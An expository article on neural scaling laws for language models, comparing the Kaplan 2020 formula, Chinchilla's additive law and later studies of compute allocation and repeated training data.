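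Kaplan and colleagues themselves compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to most details of its molecules. They thought their formulas might similarly relate loss to size without reference to most details of the network. They hoped someone would find a theory from which the formulas would follow, the "statistical mechanics" underlying this "thermodynamics".

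The evidence for such generality is much stronger in physics. *Universal scaling behavior of non-equilibrium phase transitions* reproduces a plot in which eight fluids follow one curve as they change between liquid and gas, and another in which five gases share one scaling function. The 2020 overfitting plot covers many sizes of one architecture trained on one collection of text. Kaplan's group wrote that they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language and which were universal.

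### How much text a model needs

Because overfitting depends on x alone, a limit on overfitting is a limit on x, and that gives a minimum dataset size for each model. Kaplan and colleagues set the limit at 2 percent, citing the variation of about 0.02 between runs with different random seeds. The condition is

(1 + x)^0.103 ≤ 1.02, so 1 + x ≤ 1.02^(1/0.103) = 1.21.

Hence x may be at most 0.21. Putting in the definition of x and solving for D gives

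D ≥ (D_c/0.21) × (N/N_c)^0.738,

which is about 5,500 × N^0.738. They published it in rounded form as

D ≳ 5 × 10^3 × N^0.74,

where D is the number of unique tokens.

For one billion parameters, the published rule requires 23 billion tokens, slightly more than the 22 billion available for training. At 22 billion tokens, x is 0.23 and the penalty is 2.2 percent. This is why Kaplan and colleagues wrote that models below a billion parameters could train on their dataset with minimal overfitting, while their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, would overfit mildly. The formula gives a penalty of nearly 3 percent for that model.

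For 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, the rule requires about 10^12 tokens. GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens, some of them more than once, according to *the scaling inconsistency*, a blog post about the scaling papers of 2020. Even if all 300 billion had been unique, x would have been 0.77 and the penalty 6 percent. The rule concerns models trained until their test loss stops falling, so this is not an estimate of GPT-3's actual loss. When compute is limited, Kaplan's group advised stopping training while the loss is still about 10 percent above that point and using the saved compute to train a larger model.

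The exponent also explains the best-known version of the rule, that a model with 8 times the parameters needs only about 5 times the data. To keep x constant, D must grow by a factor of 8^0.74, or about 4.7. Doubling the parameters requires about 67 percent more data. The number of unique tokens needed per parameter therefore falls with size, from 23 at one billion parameters to 6 at 175 billion. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues had instead found that data needs grow faster than model size.

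The rule is approximate because it depends on the chosen tolerance, and tightening that from 2 percent to 1 percent doubles the data requirement. The 2 percent tolerance is also loose, since the loss varied by only 0.02 nats between random seeds. For a billion-parameter model with a loss of 2.3 nats, that variation is 0.9 percent of the loss, and keeping overfitting within it would take 59 billion tokens.

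The exact value of the exponent matters more for large models. The joint fit gives 0.74, while the exponents of the two separate curves, 0.076 and 0.095, give 0.80. With either value, a model with 8 times the parameters needs about 5 times the data. But starting from the same 23 billion tokens at one billion parameters, an exponent of 0.80 leads to 1.4 × 10^12 tokens at 175 billion. Better regularization than the fixed dropout used in 2020 might lower the data requirement.

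### Two trends that cannot both continue

The data rule conflicts with the same paper's advice on using compute efficiently. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size for a given amount of training compute, C, grows as C^0.73. The dataset would then have to grow as C^0.54 to keep overfitting constant. But the number of tokens processed in their compute-efficient runs grew only as C^0.26, because they put most of any extra compute into larger models, a policy that Hoffmann and colleagues later overturned.

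Ten times the compute thus requires 3.5 times as much unique text, but the model sees only 1.8 times as much, even if no token is repeated. On this path, x keeps rising, from about 0.3 at one PF-day to 3.7 at 10,000 PF-days, as calculated from the constants in the paper's appendix.

The rising shortage of data eventually makes the predicted losses impossible. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the loss of compute-efficient models with

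L(C) = (3.1 × 10^8/C)^0.050, with C in PF-days.

The data curve L(D) gives the lowest loss that a model of any size can reach on D unique tokens. Because the number of tokens grows slowly with compute, this limit falls only about half as fast as L(C).

| Compute (PF-days) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss predicted from compute | Lowest loss the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
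| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

In the last row, the compute trend predicts a lower loss than the data trend allows for any model trained on that much text. At least one trend must fail by the point where they cross, which Kaplan et al. estimated at roughly 10^4 PF-days, 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 1.7 nats per token.

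These figures are uncertain by a factor of ten either way because the two trends have such similar slopes that a small shift in either one moves their crossing point a long way. The paper's rounded constants illustrate this. The table uses the appendix's figure of 20 billion tokens for compute-efficient training at one PF-day. The main text gives 40 billion because it assumes larger batches, which use more tokens to save time. With that figure, the trends cross at about 10^5 PF-days, 6 × 10^12 parameters and 1.49 nats.

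Kaplan and colleagues saw the crossing mainly as a sign that their laws would break down there or earlier. They also conjectured that 1.7 nats might approximate the entropy of text, reasoning that if models cannot usefully grow past this size without far more data, they may by then have extracted all the reliable information in text.

Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues studied the same problem with small images, for which they could estimate the floor. They found the same kind of crossing, and showed that changing the exponent for the best model size by 5 percent moves it a long way. Their result also counts against the conjecture that the crossing lies at the entropy of the data, at least for images. The two trends crossed in the reducible loss, which is the loss after subtracting the floor, so the models could still improve at that point.

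Henighan and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they called plausible but did not test. A small model learns only part of what it could from one pass through a text, so its learning curve stays well above L(D). Larger models learn more from each token, and their curves come closer to L(D). On this account, the compute trend is steep only because smaller models learn inefficiently. Eventually a model would learn nearly everything on the first pass, so repeating the data would not help, and the compute trend would have to bend and follow the slower data trend.

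They also plotted GPT-3's learning curves next to the data trend from the earlier paper. In *the scaling inconsistency*, the blogger reads this plot as showing the full GPT-3 already close to the limit. The comparison is rough, because GPT-3 used somewhat different text and contexts twice as long. The blogger predicted from it that developers would start using more of their extra compute to train on more data, and that training on text alone would not remain productive much beyond GPT-3, since the Common Crawl web collection held only 410 billion tokens. The first prediction came true with Chinchilla in 2022. The second relied on too low an estimate of the available text, as Chinchilla alone trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

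### Models near and beyond the crossing

Chinchilla used about 6,800 PF-days of compute by the 6N rule, close to the predicted crossing. It trained on more than 10^12 tokens but had only 70 billion parameters, a fourteenth of the size at which the trends were predicted to cross. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, came closer in size. Chinchilla does not show what would have happened if the 2020 paper's trends had been followed, because it had fewer parameters and more training data than the paper extrapolated for that much compute.

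Dividing compute differently between parameters and data removes most of the conflict. If the number of tokens grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the lower limit on loss set by the data curve falls as C^−0.048. This is almost as fast as the 2020 compute trend, so the two lines are nearly parallel and need not cross at any practical scale. The crossing near 10^12 parameters therefore resulted largely from how the 2020 paper divided compute.

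The power laws could also break down if the data have a finite number of underlying features. In a theoretical model by Maloney and colleagues, the laws hold only while both N and D are well below that number. They wrote in 2022 that no experiment on large language models had yet shown this breakdown, and the number of such features in natural text is unknown.

The estimate of 1.7 nats is hard to check against newer models, which use other tokenizers and test texts. Kaplan and colleagues report 4.3 characters per token, so their estimate converts to roughly 0.57 bits per character, or per byte for plain English text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* gives a similar floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The agreement is striking for a guess made in 2020, but it is partly luck, because the alternative crossing at 1.49 nats would convert to 0.50 bits, and the newer measurements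 used different text and much shorter contexts.

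## Chinchilla's additive formula and the dispute over compute allocation

The 2020 formula gives the loss of a model that trains on a fixed dataset until its test loss stops falling. By 2022, however, developers of large models usually had a fixed amount of compute and more text than they could use, so they had to choose between a larger model and a longer training run. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times as large, trained on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the number of tokens should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each. They also fitted a new formula for L(N,D), which soon replaced the old one.

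### Three estimates from over 400 runs

Hoffmann's group trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, counting embeddings, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of the models in Kaplan et al. (2020) had fewer than 100 million. In each run, the learning rate fell by a factor of ten over the run's planned length.

The group estimated the best division of compute in three ways. First, they took the learning curves of models with up to 10 billion parameters, each trained for four different planned lengths, and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. Second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and fitted a parabola to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs and calculated its minimum for a given amount of compute.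 If the best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute, the three methods give a = 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with the 2020 value of 0.73.

These exponents look alike, but the third leads to quite different advice for large models. By the first method, the best number of tokens per parameter stays near 20 at every size. This is the rule of thumb that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) and many other texts repeat. By the third, it rises from 27 for a model with one billion parameters to 41 at 10 billion and 61 at 67 billion. So the famous ratio of 20 does not come from the published formula. (With the constants from a later refit, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), the third exponent becomes 0.51.)

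For Gopher's compute budget, the methods estimated the best size at 40 to 70 billion parameters, at most a quarter of Gopher's size. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at the upper end of that range. It answered 67.6 percent of the questions in MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher. Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, which lowered the loss in separate tests, so the optimizer may account for some of the gain. But Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher on nearly every benchmark, which is hard to explain if Gopher's size had been about right.

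Hoffmann et al. also compared the two recommendations directly at 10^21 operations, training a model of 2.80 billion parameters according to their own and one of 4.74 billion according to that of Kaplan et al. The smaller model reached a lower loss. But their formula predicts a gap of only about 0.015 nats, less than the 0.02 that Kaplan et al. expected between random seeds, so this test adds little evidence.

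### The additive law

The formula from the third method is

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. D is the number of tokens seen. The two exponents are rounded, which matters at large scale, so the calculations here use the values 0.3392 and 0.2849 listed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*.

| | Parameters | Tokens seen | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Loss |
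|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.693 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.920 |
| Best split of Gopher's compute | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.693 | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |

Gopher's data term is four times its parameter term. Moving compute from parameters to tokens, as Chinchilla did, lowers the data term by 0.079 nats and raises the parameter term by only 0.032. The third row shows that the minimum is flat, since a model with 40 billion parameters would have a loss just 0.002 nats lower than Chinchilla's. Chinchilla's success is therefore evidence for a model smaller than Gopher, but not strong evidence for how much smaller.

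To find the minimum, replace D by C/(6N) and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The condition is

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β,

and it follows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). The term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly, so its resource has to grow faster.

Hoffmann and colleagues justified the sum by splitting the loss into three parts: the entropy of text, the gap between that entropy and the loss of the best possible model with N parameters, and the gap between that model's loss and the loss of the model produced by a single pass over D tokens. The second part depends only on N. The split is exact, but the third part could also depend on N, since a single pass might leave a large model further from its best than a small one. The group assumed that it depends on D alone, citing theory in which the speed of single-pass training does not depend on the number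 of parameters.

The additive form rests on that assumption. The theory Hoffmann et al. cited gives an exponent of 1/2 on N for two-layer networks, and at most 1/2 on D. The fitted exponents are both well below 1/2, so the theory applies at best loosely to transformers.

### What changed from the 2020 formula

The additive law sets a minimum loss of 1.69 nats. This nearly equals the 1.7 that Kaplan's group had suggested as the entropy of text, but the two studies used different text and tokenizers, so the match is probably a coincidence.

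The additive law also has no interaction between parameters and data. No term contains both N and D, so the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is zero everywhere. Going from 100 million to 200 million parameters therefore lowers the loss by 0.16 nats with any amount of data, whereas under the 2020 formula the same step helps nearly twice as much with ten billion tokens as with one billion.

The additive law is still a scaling function once the floor is subtracted:

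L − E = (A/N^α) × (1 + y), with y = (B/A) × N^α/D^β.

The 2020 formula has (1 + x)^0.103 in the same place, so both formulas predict that measurements at many sizes will fall on one curve when plotted against one rescaled variable. The formulas differ in the shape of that curve and in whether a floor is first subtracted from the loss.

The change in D from unique tokens to tokens seen is easier to miss. The data term of 2020 measures how much a model loses from having too little text, however long it trains. The data term of 2022 measures how much a model could still gain from a longer run on fresh text. A model can have a large data term in this second sense while it has plenty of unread text available. (The final Chinchilla run did repeat some sources. It went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the largest web collection 1.24 times.)

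### An earlier sum with a floor

The additive form is older than either study. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, trained models on three language datasets and six image datasets, shrinking both the models and the data in steps. The largest language dataset had 100 million words and the largest language model 41 million parameters. With dataset size n and model size m, their central expression is

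e(m,n) = a/n^α + b/m^β + c,

which is the additive law in other letters. Here n counts the examples or words in the training set, so it corresponds to D as Kaplan's group used it.

They reached this form by simplifying a more general one. They had observed that error falls as a power of model size down to a level set by the dataset, and as a power of dataset size down to a level set by the model. Their first formula let a and α vary with model size and b and β vary with dataset size, which allows almost any interaction between the two sizes. They then made all four constant, and wrote that they did not claim to have found the true relationship.

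A sum of this kind grows without limit as m or n shrinks, while a real model can do no worse than guess at random. They therefore wrapped the sum in an outer function, which amounts to

error = e₀ × e/√(e² + η²),

where e₀ is the error of random guessing and η sets where the transition occurs. For small e this is close to a constant times e, so the plain sum returns. For large e it levels off at e₀. The outer function also brings back an interaction with the same sign as in the 2020 formula, because it bends downward as e grows, although the effect fades as models improve.

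The fit had an average relative error below 1 percent, with a standard deviation below 5 percent, on configurations left out of the fitting. For ImageNet and the largest language dataset, Rosenfeld and colleagues predicted the results of full-size training from models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters and up to an eighth of the data, with errors under 5 percent. But the models were tiny by later standards, and they used the same training settings at every size.

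### The second formula of 2020

The 2020 formula for L(N,D) cannot give an allocation of compute, because it does not contain compute. Two runs with the same N and D can use very different amounts of compute, depending on how many passes they make over the data. The difference between the recommended exponents, 0.73 in the 2020 paper and 0.5 in the Chinchilla paper, therefore cannot be explained by the 2020 formula and the additive law alone.

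Kaplan and colleagues measured the exponent of 0.73 from learning curves, and explained it with a different formula:

L(N,S) = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S,

with α_N = 0.077, α_S = 0.76, N_c = 6.5 × 10^13 and S_c = 2,100. S is the number of training steps, adjusted to what a run with very large batches would need. They fitted the formula to whole learning curves after the initial warmup, on enough text that overfitting played no part. L(N,S) has no floor, and as a plain sum it has no interaction either.

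Training for S steps with B tokens per batch costs C = 6NBS. Kaplan's group found that there is a critical batch size, above which larger batches waste compute, and that it rises as the loss falls, in proportion to L^(−1/α_B) with α_B = 0.21. Replacing S by C/(6NB) and setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives

α_N × (N_c/N)^α_N = α_S × (S_c/S)^α_S.

At the best allocation, the step term is therefore α_N/α_S, or about 10 percent, of the parameter term. The advice to stop training while the loss is still 10 percent above its final value comes from this ratio. The group estimates that a run that stops there needs 65 percent less compute than one that reaches the same loss with a smaller model trained to within 2 percent of convergence.

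Since the two terms keep a fixed proportion, both shrink in step with the loss. N then grows as L^(−1/0.077), S as L^(−1/0.76) and B as L^(−1/0.21), that is, with powers of about −13.0, −1.3 and −4.8. Compute is proportional to their product, so it grows as L^−19.1, and

N ∝ C^(13.0/19.1) = C^0.68.

Kaplan and colleagues predict that the optimal model size N grows as compute to the power 0.71, close to the measured exponent of 0.73. With either exponent, most of the growth in compute goes into N, because the loss falls so slowly as N increases. The exponent on training steps is ten times as large, so a small increase in steps is enough to keep the step term in proportion to the N term.

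With a fixed large batch, the number of tokens seen is proportional to the number of training steps S, so L(N,S) becomes an additive law with no floor and an exponent of 0.76 on tokens. The rule β/(α+β) then gives 0.91, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's group measured before adjusting for batch size. The 2022 additive law is therefore best read as a successor to L(N,S), with a floor added and very different exponents.

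| Formula | What it pairs with N | Floor | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019 | Dataset size | Yes | Only through the outer function |
| Kaplan and colleagues, L(N,D) | Unique tokens, with early stopping | No | Yes |
| Kaplan and colleagues, L(N,S) | Training steps on ample text | No | No |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Tokens seen, in about one pass | Yes | No |

### What L(N,D) would recommend if D were tokens seen

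One can still ask what the 2020 formula would imply if its D meant tokens seen. This is an illustration only, since it changes what the formula describes. With C = 6ND, the loss becomes

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + 6 × D_c × N/C]^α_D.

Raising a positive quantity to a positive power does not move its minimum, so the outer exponent α_D drops out and only the sum in the brackets matters. Inside the brackets, N has the exponent α_N/α_D, which is 0.076/0.103 = 0.74 in the joint fit, and D has the exponent 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

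N ∝ C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_D)) = C^(1/1.74) ≈ C^0.58.

The number of training tokens would then grow as C^0.42. This is closer to Chinchilla's 2022 recommendation than to that of Kaplan et al. in 2020, which shows that the 2020 exponent of 0.73 for parameters depended little on L(N,D).

The constants are less reassuring than the exponent. For Gopher's compute, they put the best split at about 240 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens, close to Gopher's own. The constants were fitted to runs that could repeat their training text until the model stopped improving, and a model learns less from a single pass over the same number of tokens. The calculation therefore probably overstates the value of tokens in a single pass.

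### Accounting for the gap between 0.73 and 0.5

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that the learning-rate schedule had pushed the 2020 conclusion toward larger models. The 2020 runs lowered the learning rate on a schedule planned for about 130 billion tokens, and the analysis used losses from partway through. The rate is still high at such a point, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there, and shorter training looks less effective than it is. In tests by Hoffmann and colleagues, planning the schedule for over 25 percent more steps than the model took clearly raised the loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a similar account, attributing the bias to the early, unconverged part of the 2020 runs.

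The schedule affects the loss, but Hoffmann's group did not show that it changes the best model size. Two studies in 2024 checked this and found only a small effect.

Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, looked at how the two groups counted parameters. In a transformer of fixed proportions, the embeddings grow with the width and everything else grows with its cube. From the sizes of Hoffmann's models they obtained

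total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3),

where N leaves out embeddings. At about 10 million non-embedding parameters, embeddings make up half of the total. In much smaller models they dominate, and ten times the non-embedding parameters only slightly more than doubles the total. The parameter term of the additive law then falls slowly as N grows, so N has to grow faster to keep up with the data term.

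Pearce and Song put this relation into the additive law and generated artificial learning curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion, as in the 2020 study. When they analysed these curves with embeddings left out of both parameters and compute, the best model size grew as C^0.74 with the original constants and C^0.78 with the refitted ones, although the laws used to generate the curves have exponents of 0.46 and 0.51 respectively. At these sizes, the true relation between compute and the best model size is not a power law, but it looks like one over a limited range.

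The same simulation explains most of a second discrepancy. In the additive law, the reducible loss of the best models falls as C^−0.155, while Kaplan's group found that total loss falls as C^−0.057 at a fixed batch size. Leaving out embeddings and fitting a power law with no floor to the simulated curves gives an exponent of −0.066.

They then trained five real models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and contexts of only 16 tokens. The exponent was 0.49 when N included embeddings and 0.74 when it did not. Changing the learning-rate schedule had much less effect, with exponents of 0.49 for a constant rate, 0.46 for one planned decay per model and 0.49 for several. These models are very small, but *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports similar results for larger two-layer transformers. In those models, parameters and data grow at nearly equal rates if N includes embeddings, and the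 exponent for N is 0.74 if it does not. The paper adds that schedules and other factors may matter more in deeper models.

Porian and colleagues instead reran the 2020 experiment. They trained 16 sizes of model, from 5 to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two collections of web text. They began with settings close to those of Kaplan's group and then changed them one after another:

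| Setting | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best size at Chinchilla's compute, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of 2020 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer's compute included | 0.70 | 0.71 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 | 292 billion |
| Decay matched to each run's length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 183 billion |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 77 billion |

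The reproduction starts near 0.88, the 2020 value before the adjustment for batch size. The first correction adds the computation in the last layer. This layer holds over 90 percent of the parameters used in each token's computation in the smallest model, and about 8 percent in the largest. Leaving it out therefore greatly underestimates the compute that small models use. The correction is close to Pearce and Song's because in many models the last layer and the token embeddings are the same matrix.

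The next correction concerns warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises. Kaplan et al. used 3,000 warmup steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Small models would have done best with fewer tokens in total, so they had to train too long to finish warmup. As a result, the best number of tokens seemed to rise slowly with compute, and the best model size quickly. Porian's group instead set each model's warmup to one token per parameter.

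The last row addresses batch size. With half a million tokens per batch, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. The group chose a batch size and learning rate for each model size, along with a third setting that smooths the optimizer's estimates when batches are small. They kept the learning rate constant after warmup and still came within 15 percent of Chinchilla's size. Matching the decay to the run had moved the exponent by only 0.03, which rules out decay as the main cause. Decay did lower the loss, and by more at larger compute.

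The final 0.50 is open to some doubt. Porian and colleagues tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured that ratio. They consider this unlikely, partly because the original settings already suited longer runs of small models. They also used far less compute than Hoffmann's group.

The two studies agree on the counting problem but not on how much of the gap it explains. Pearce and Song get from an exponent of 0.5 to 0.74 by changing the counting alone. In the reruns by Porian's group, counting accounts for only about two fifths of the drop from 0.84 to 0.50. Part of the difference comes from the starting points, since the published 0.73 had already been adjusted for batch size. When Porian's group tuned the optimizer but left the last layer and the warmup as in 2020, they got 0.72. The remaining factor is the warmup, which Pearce and Song did not examine.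 Evidently the effects do not add up, so assigning each a fixed share would be misleading.

These errors all shrink as models grow, but the exponent fitted to small models was used to plan large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that by 2023 the switch to Chinchilla's allocation was equivalent to increasing compute about 3.7 times. They assumed that the additive law is true and that developers had followed the 2020 advice, though the second assumption is uncertain for many models. Within the range of the 2020 runs, the two allocations perform about equally well.

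### The shape of L(N,D) was not at issue

Neither reconciliation tested how parameters and data combine. Pearce and Song list the additive form among their assumptions. Porian and colleagues found the best model size for each budget from their loss curves, without fitting a formula for L(N,D).

Measurements of the best model size could not have shown whether N and D interact. An additive law and a coupled law with the same inner constants have their minimum at the same N and D, for the same reason that α_D dropped out above. An exponent of 0.5 is therefore equally consistent with a strong interaction and with none. The outer exponent still matters in practice, because fitting it changes the inner constants. Videau and colleagues, who challenge the additive law with a coupled one, find that the recommended tokens per parameter can differ 100-fold at the largest compute budgets.

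The results in Hoffmann et al. suggest that the additive formula is not exact. Under the formula, the best model size follows an exact power law in compute, which is a straight line on log-log axes. In their data the line bends slightly, so fits to the small, middle and large runs give different slopes. The formula also fits the low-compute runs worse, and their fitting method gave such outliers little weight. They suggested that at very large budgets the best models might be even smaller than their fits predicted.

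Estimates of the floor were no more reliable. Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor to the lowest loss at each level of compute and estimated the floor at 2.01 nats. Adding one measurement to the fit lowered the estimate to 1.78, and adding two lowered it to 1.68.

These studies also did not vary the number of unique tokens separately from the number of tokens seen, so they did not test the 2020 claims about overfitting, including the rule that data needs grow as N^0.74. Unlike Kaplan's group, Porian's group released its losses, and *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses losses from 238 of its runs as a substitute for the missing 2020 data when comparing formulas. All 238 are single-epoch runs, so they can show how model size and training length together affect loss, but not what happens when training runs out of new text.

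## Tests with repeated data

The 2020 formula applies to models that reuse a fixed dataset until the test loss stops falling. The additive law is based on single-epoch runs, which cannot test the formula in that setting. Since 2023, several groups have studied the setting again, using larger models than those of 2020 and counting unique tokens separately from tokens seen.

When data is repeated, a formula for loss needs three variables: the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens seen, and the number of unique tokens. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff et al. (2023) trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on 55 billion tokens each. Some models saw 55 billion unique tokens once, and others saw 1.25 billion unique tokens 44 times. On an average of 19 language tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, the first group scored 20.9 and the second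 14.1. A formula with only N and D predicts the same loss for both groups if D means tokens seen. If D means unique tokens, it predicts the same loss after one pass through the data as after twenty.

### How fast repeated text loses value

Muennighoff's group kept the additive law but replaced D with "effective data", the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

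U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant. The formula comes from assuming that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so the total is the sum of a geometric series, which the exponential approximates.

The fit gave R* = 15.4. With this value, four epochs are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, 16 epochs to 10.6 times as much, and 64 epochs to 16.1 times as much. The limit is 16.4 times, however many epochs are run. In the measurements, too, the first few repeats were nearly as good as fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion unique tokens.

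The group trained more than 400 models on web text, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 1,500 epochs, and used 182 runs for the fit. But the fitted value of R* does not carry over to other studies. Lovelace and colleagues got 7.8 with standard weight decay and 14.0 with ten times as much. R* may also depend on the amount of text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for linear regression that the useful number of passes grows with the size of the dataset, logarithmically in one case, whereas the effective-data formula allows the same number for a dataset of any size.

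Muennighoff and colleagues treated excess parameters the same way. The compute-optimal number of parameters for the unique tokens is about one for every 20 tokens. Parameters beyond that number lose value with a decay constant of 5.3, so the effective number levels off at 6.3 times the optimal one. Because extra parameters lose value sooner than extra passes over the data, the formula allocates most additional compute to more epochs.

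Lovelace and colleagues dispute this. Muennighoff's group had fitted the underlying additive law to losses from Hoffmann's runs, and the resulting constants explain only 71 percent of the variance in the group's own single-epoch losses. Refitted constants explain 99 percent. With the refitted constants, the constant for excess parameters rises from 5.3 to about 3,300, so the formula effectively stops discounting excess parameters, and the recommendation shifts toward larger models.

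Direct tests have been inconclusive. Lovelace's group compared two models at equal compute on 500 million unique tokens. The model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for 3 epochs, reached a loss 0.09 nats lower than the one with 950 million parameters, trained for 7 epochs. With 25 billion unique tokens, Muennighoff's group got a lower loss from a model 27 percent smaller than the optimal size under the additive law, a result the refit does not explain.

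This formula lets the loss level off but never rise, because neither effective quantity can shrink. In the experiments, however, the loss did rise. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained models for one epoch on 100 million tokens, those with more than 2 billion parameters did clearly worse than those with 200 million to 1 billion. They suspected weak regularization was the cause and excluded most such runs from the fit. They argued that this omission does little harm in practice, since one can stop training or choose a smaller model. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that loss rose after too many repeats, both in fine-tuning and with ordinary pre-training text.

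### A formula with a term for overfitting

In *Practical Scaling Laws*, published in May 2026, Christopher Bryant and Hao Liu propose a formula in which the loss can rise with model size:

L(N,D,T) = E + (L_0 − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ.

Here D is the number of unique tokens and T the number of tokens seen. The first term of h is large when the model has too few parameters, and the second when it hasn't trained for long enough. The third represents overfitting, which increases with the number of parameters but decreases as the amount of unique text grows. If every token is new, the third term is negligible, and h is small, the formula becomes the additive law, with A = (L_0 − E) × a and B = (L_0 − E) × b.

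L_0 is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability, 10.8 nats for 50,257 tokens, so it needs no fitting. As h grows, h/(1 + h) approaches 1 and the loss approaches L_0. The 2020 formula and the additive law have no such upper limit. For a dataset of a single token, the 2020 formula gives at least 23 nats, more than twice L_0. The limit matters much less at ordinary scales. With h = 0.1, it lowers the reducible loss by about 9 percent.

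In this formula, as in the 2020 one, extra parameters also help more when there is more unique text, as long as the model is not yet too large for its dataset. Part of this interaction comes from the ceiling, which bends the loss downward as h grows, and part comes from the overfitting term, which contains both N and D.

The overfitting term does not depend on T, so it applies from the first pass through the data. The one-epoch runs by Muennighoff's group, in which the largest models did worse, are consistent with this. Lovelace's group instead extended the additive law with a penalty that is zero for a single epoch and grows with each repeat.

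The two groups also define loss differently. Bryant and Liu define L as the lowest validation loss during a run, which further training can never raise, while Lovelace's group uses the loss at the end. But Bryant and Liu recorded the loss at the end of the run in three of their own four experiments. Muennighoff's group, whose results they also use, did the same. The overfitting term may therefore include some of the damage from training too long.

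### The hold-out tests

Bryant and Liu fitted their formula to nine sets of training runs. Four were their own: small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), image networks trained on photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), networks that predict the pressure of a fluid in a porous material (Darcy), and transformers with up to 29 million parameters trained on simple stories (TinyStories). The other five came from published language-model experiments. Of those five, only Muennighoff's group repeated data.

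For each set they did two tests. In one they left out the roughly 10 percent of runs with the most compute, and in the other they left out the runs with the most unique data. They fitted each formula to the remaining runs and predicted the losses of the runs they had left out. They repeated this on 200 random resamples of the runs used for fitting. Their formula had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 tests. In those 16, the next-best formula's error was typically 1.5 times as large.

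For the Muennighoff group's highest-compute runs, the errors were about 6 percent for the new formula, 8 percent for the effective-data formula and 9 percent for the additive law. For those with the largest datasets, the errors were about 5, 7 and 11 percent.

The new formula did worse than a competing formula in two tests. On the TinyStories runs that used the most compute, its error was 0.183 in log loss, against 0.079 for the effective-data formula, and the additive law also did better. This result is awkward because TinyStories is the only language experiment that Bryant and Liu designed themselves, and they call it the natural setting for studying many epochs. On the largest MNIST datasets, the new formula did only slightly worse than the additive law, with an error of 0.137 against 0.124.

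Eight of the 16 wins come from experiments without repeated data. In these experiments T equals D, so the overfitting term only adds a second power law in the amount of data. In the fit to Hoffmann's runs, the term makes up 64 percent of h at the centre of the measured range, although those models were trained on their text about once. Such wins show that a more flexible curve predicts better, but they are not evidence that the term measures overfitting. Bryant and Liu also left the 2020 formula out of the comparison, so these tests do not show how well it would have performed.

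### A best model size for a fixed dataset

With unlimited training, the middle term of h disappears. The first term falls as N grows and the third rises, so the loss has a minimum at

N* = [α × a × D^δ/(γ × c)]^(1/(α+γ)).

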